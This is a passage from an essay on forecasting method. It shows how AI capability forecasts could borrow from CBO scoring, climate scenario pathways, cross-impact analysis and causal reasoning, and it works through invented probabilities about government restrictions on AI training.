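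AI forecasters could copy the way the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) checks its accuracy. CBO estimates the cost of each bill, and after the year ends it adds the estimates for new laws to its old projection before measuring the error. If a government restricted AI training, forecasters could publish how many months of delay they expected, then add that delay to their old forecast before measuring its error. These estimates would be harder to check, because nobody can observe when a capability would have arrived without the restriction.

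### Climate scenarios

Climate scientists deal with a longer chain of causes. Population, wealth and technology affect emissions, emissions affect the climate, and both climate change and the fear of it may affect what governments do about emissions. Researchers divide this chain into parts that different groups can study at the same time.

The physical part uses Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which describe how greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate might change. The four original pathways are named after the extra heating they would cause in 2100, which is 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. The social part uses five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), such as a world of rivalry between regions (SSP3) and one of rapid growth based on fossil fuels (SSP5). In their basic form, the SSPs include no new climate policy. A third set of assumptions covers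 policy, including how soon countries cooperate and which emissions they restrict.

Researchers recombine the parts using models of the economy, energy and land use. They start with one of the five societies and add policies, usually by raising the price of carbon, until its emissions produce the chosen amount of heating. SSP2-4.5, for example, is a middle-of-the-road society with enough climate policy to limit heating to 4.5 watts. Some combinations don't work. In Riahi and colleagues' 2017 overview of the SSPs, only SSP5 reached 8.5 watts, and no model could get SSP3 down to 2.6.

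This arrangement works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a climate modeller given the concentrations doesn't need to know which society produced them. AI forecasters could try something similar with compute. Engineers would estimate what AI could do if compute grew by 50 per cent, threefold or fivefold a year, while economists and political scientists worked out which events would lead to each rate. But society also affects AI in other ways, for instance through how much of its research a laboratory hands over to AI systems, so two worlds with the same compute could have quite different AI.

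Climate scenarios also omit some feedback. The growth projections in the SSPs leave out damage from climate change, so heat, floods and failed harvests do not harm the economy even in the hottest scenarios. Researchers usually estimate the damage afterwards. If it would be large enough to reduce output and emissions, the original scenario is inconsistent.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

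In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). He argued that policymakers need probabilities to judge risks, and that if experts don't supply them, less expert people will make up their own.

In an invented example, climate models give an 80 per cent chance of more than 3°C of warming with high emissions and a 10 per cent chance with low emissions. If the two emissions scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is 45 per cent. If high emissions have only a one in five chance, it is 24 per cent. The overall chance therefore depends on how likely high emissions are, which can't be determined by improving the climate models.

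Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurement, whereas a scenario of society depends on choices that people have not yet made. They thought that experts who assigned probabilities to such scenarios would hide the uncertainty by making their opinions look like science.

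This is a strong objection to treating such numbers as measurements, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how high to build a sea wall. Any height she chooses implies some view of how likely the worst cases are. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is more convincing when the reader is a government that can itself determine emissions, because a government has little use for an estimate of how likely it is to pass its own laws.

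Later events supported Schneider's prediction that users would supply their own probabilities. Many researchers called the highest pathway, RCP8.5, "business as usual", and readers took it as the world's likely future. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called this misleading. RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. They thought existing policies would instead lead to roughly 3°C of warming, and they asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

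Other climate scientists were less impressed. The blog RealClimate (2020) did not object to dropping the phrase but called the change "not very substantive". In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. Caution is also warranted because warming may release carbon from soils and permafrost, so moderate emissions could still lead to high concentrations.

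Readers of an AI survey can make the same mistake with a date that assumes "no major disruption".

### The UK government's AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores each of six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. An earlier set of scenarios, from 2023, included labour displacement in adoption. The office separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs.

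| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Adoption | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited | Losses in certain roles and sectors |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Significant | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most of a remote worker's tasks | Wide, but people stay involved in most tasks | Some losses and many new jobs |
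| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth, from 2029 | Rapid, with people removed from most tasks | Widespread losses |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Hurried by an arms race | Widespread losses |

The first two scenarios have the same capability score but different levels of adoption, and the next two roughly follow this pattern. A minister can therefore use them to check whether a retraining scheme would still make sense if AI became as capable as expected but employers adopted it more or less widely. She couldn't do this if every scenario with more capable AI also had more adoption.

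The office scores capability separately but still treats it as dependent on society. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. In Slow Burn, it slows because of limits on compute, data and the design of AI systems. A peace agreement might restore progress in Open Frontier but not in Slow Burn, so two scenarios with the same capability score can have very different prospects after 2030.

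None of the Government Office for Science's scenarios combines very high capability with low adoption. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that laws, organisations or culture could prevent this. Some gaps are unavoidable, because six uncertainties, each either high or low, produce 64 combinations. In 2023, with five uncertainties, the office started with 32 combinations, discarded those that seemed incoherent, and had experts choose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13.

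The office chose the scenarios for variety and gives no probabilities, so it would be wrong to infer that Take-Off has a one in five chance. It also leaves out action by the UK government, because officials will use the scenarios to test possible policies. CBO leaves out new laws for much the same reason. A minister deciding this year how much to spend on each risk will still need some idea of the odds.

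### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis estimates how one event would change the probabilities of others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and used it in a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer program for the method in 1968.

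Suppose a panel judges two events, each as if the other had not happened. It gives a 40 per cent chance that AI will be able to process complex insurance claims by 2035, and a 30 per cent chance that governments will cap training compute by then. The panel also thinks that if the capability came first, public alarm would raise the chance of a cap to 60 per cent. If a cap came first, the panel thinks the chance of the capability would fall to 10 per cent.

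The early programs decided events in random order. Both events happen in 24 per cent of runs (0.4 × 0.6) when the program decides the capability first, and in 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1) when it decides the cap first. Over thousands of runs, the capability arrives in 35.5 per cent, governments impose a cap in 36 per cent, and both happen in 13.5 per cent.

The order of events matters a great deal in this example, but the program effectively chooses it at random. In reality, the order depends on how fast engineers and legislators work. A forecaster can account for this by deciding the events one year at a time, and some later versions of the method followed changes over time.

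The method can also expose contradictions in a panellist's estimates. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) considers two events with probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent. Out of 100 possible futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The chance of the first event, given the second, is therefore between 10 out of 60 (17 per cent) and 50 out of 60 (83 per cent). If the first event were the capability and the second were the cap, a panellist who gave these probabilities could not also say that the cap would make the capability impossible. She would have to change one of her answers.

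This check works only if the original probabilities already allow for the other event. Gordon notes that experts asked for a probability may or may not have allowed for it. AI timeline surveys have the same ambiguity.

The method requires 90 judgements for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and Gordon warns that experts may tire before they finish. It also covers events only in pairs, so it would miss a law that would pass only if an accident and a recession both happened. No one has proved that people estimate conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones.

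### Rewriting the question

For a capability forecast, two or three well-chosen interactions may be enough. A survey writer might start with the question "What is the chance that AI will be able to process complex claims by the end of 2035, assuming no major disruption?" She could replace it with three, with invented answers:

1. If no binding restriction on AI training takes effect by the end of 2031, what is the chance of the capability by the end of 2035? (60 per cent)
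2. If such a restriction does take effect by the end of 2031, what is the chance? (20 per cent)
3. What is the chance that such a restriction takes effect by the end of 2031? (30 per cent)

The unconditional forecast is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48 per cent. The restriction has an earlier deadline so that it has time to take effect. If both deadlines were the end of 2035, a law passed that December, after the capability had arrived, would count as a restriction that failed to prevent the capability.

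So far, the forecaster has treated the restriction as an outside event. But legislators may be more likely to act if AI has already improved rapidly. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will be able to process simple claims by the end of 2028. If it can, the chance of a restriction by the end of 2031 is 50 per cent, and if it can't, 10 per cent. The overall chance of a restriction is still 30 per cent. If nobody ever restricted training, the chance of handling complex claims by 2035 would be 90 per cent after early success and 30 per cent without it, which averages 60 per cent. If governments always restricted training, the chance would be 30 per cent after early success and 10 per cent without it, which averages 20 per cent.

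| Simple claims by 2028? | Restriction by 2031? | Chance of this path | Chance of complex claims by 2035 | Contribution to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| No | No | 45% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Total | | 100% | | 44% |

The forecast falls from 48 to 44 per cent, although the three averages are unchanged, because governments now impose restrictions mostly after early success. A restriction lowers the forecast by 60 percentage points in that case and by 20 otherwise.

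The feedback also affects how the forecaster should respond to news. If AI can process simple claims by 2028, she should raise her forecast for complex claims from 44 to 60 per cent. A forecaster who ignored politics would raise hers from 60 to 90 per cent.

Each further round of progress and response multiplies the number of paths by four, so three rounds would give 64. For more than a few rounds, a simulation such as *GATE*, with the political response added, would be more practical than a questionnaire.

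### A conditional forecast is not a causal one

The averages in the last table give the capability a 60 per cent chance of arriving if nobody restricted training and a 20 per cent chance if everybody did. The chances are different in the futures where governments actually make each choice. Of 100 possible futures, 70 have no restriction, and the capability arrives in 36 of them, or 51 per cent. The other 30 have a restriction, and the capability arrives in 8, or 27 per cent. Using these percentages to answer the first two questions gives 0.7 × 0.514 + 0.3 × 0.267, which is the correct 44 per cent.

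The restriction lowers the chance of the capability by 40 points, but someone who compared 51 per cent with 27 per cent would conclude that the reduction was only about 25. The comparison understates the effect because restrictions pass mostly in worlds where AI was already advancing fast. In Pearl's notation, 27 per cent is P(capability | restriction), and 20 per cent is P(capability | do(restriction)), the chance if someone imposed a restriction regardless of how fast AI was advancing.

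The error can be much worse. Suppose a milder restriction left a 60 per cent chance of the capability after early success, instead of 30 per cent, with everything else unchanged. The capability would arrive in 52 per cent of the futures with the restriction and 51 per cent of those without it. A legislator might conclude that the law was useless, although imposing it everywhere would lower the chance from 60 to 35 per cent.

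The opposite bias can make a law restricting AI look more effective than it is. If governments restrict AI mainly when the industry is in a slump and has lost political influence, progress in the worlds with restrictions will be slower partly because of the slump.

The same mistake can occur in the policy tests that Gordon describes. In an example about the chemical industry, he assumes that greater government intervention is certain and reruns the calculation. The chance of declining returns on research rises from 20 to 29 per cent, and he calls this a consequence of the intervention. But the experts had estimated how likely declining returns would be if intervention occurred. They may have thought of intervention partly as a sign that the industry was in trouble, in which case some of the increase is not an effect of intervention.

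A survey writer can reduce the problem by describing the state of AI at the time of the decision. In the example, she could ask respondents to suppose that AI can process simple claims at the end of 2028, and ask about 2035 with and without a restriction. The answers would be 30 per cent with the restriction and 90 per cent without it, and the difference would be the restriction's effect in that situation. She could also ask them to suppose that a law passed for a reason unrelated to AI progress, such as a deal over a budget bill.

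The right answer depends on who is asking. An investor who learns only that a restriction has passed should use 27 per cent, because its passage is also evidence about AI progress. A legislator deciding whether to pass one needs the causal estimate.

### What a capability forecast should state

The first item is the horizon, because assumptions become less likely to hold as time passes. If the chance of a binding restriction is 5 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one is 90 per cent over two years, 60 per cent over ten, and 29 per cent over 24, the shorter of the two waits in the AI Impacts survey.

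A forecaster should also list what she is holding fixed and give a date for it, as CBO does when it says its projections reflect trade policy as of a certain day. "Current policy" could mean the laws now in force, those passed but not yet in effect, or the usual pace of new laws. The list should also cover investment, including whether she assumes it will stay constant or keep growing.

Next, she has to define what would breach the assumption. She might count any law, treaty or court order that stops one of the five largest AI developers from training a general-purpose model for more than 90 days in total. Such a treaty would count whether or not respondents welcomed it, but a voluntary pause would not. A recession wouldn't count either, so she would have to allow for one in the forecast itself.

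Finally, she should give the probability that the condition will hold and a forecast for the case in which it doesn't. If she can't settle on a single probability, she can give a range. Suppose she gives the capability a 60 per cent chance if the condition holds and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the condition is 50 to 90 per cent likely to hold, her unconditional forecast is 40 to 56 per cent.
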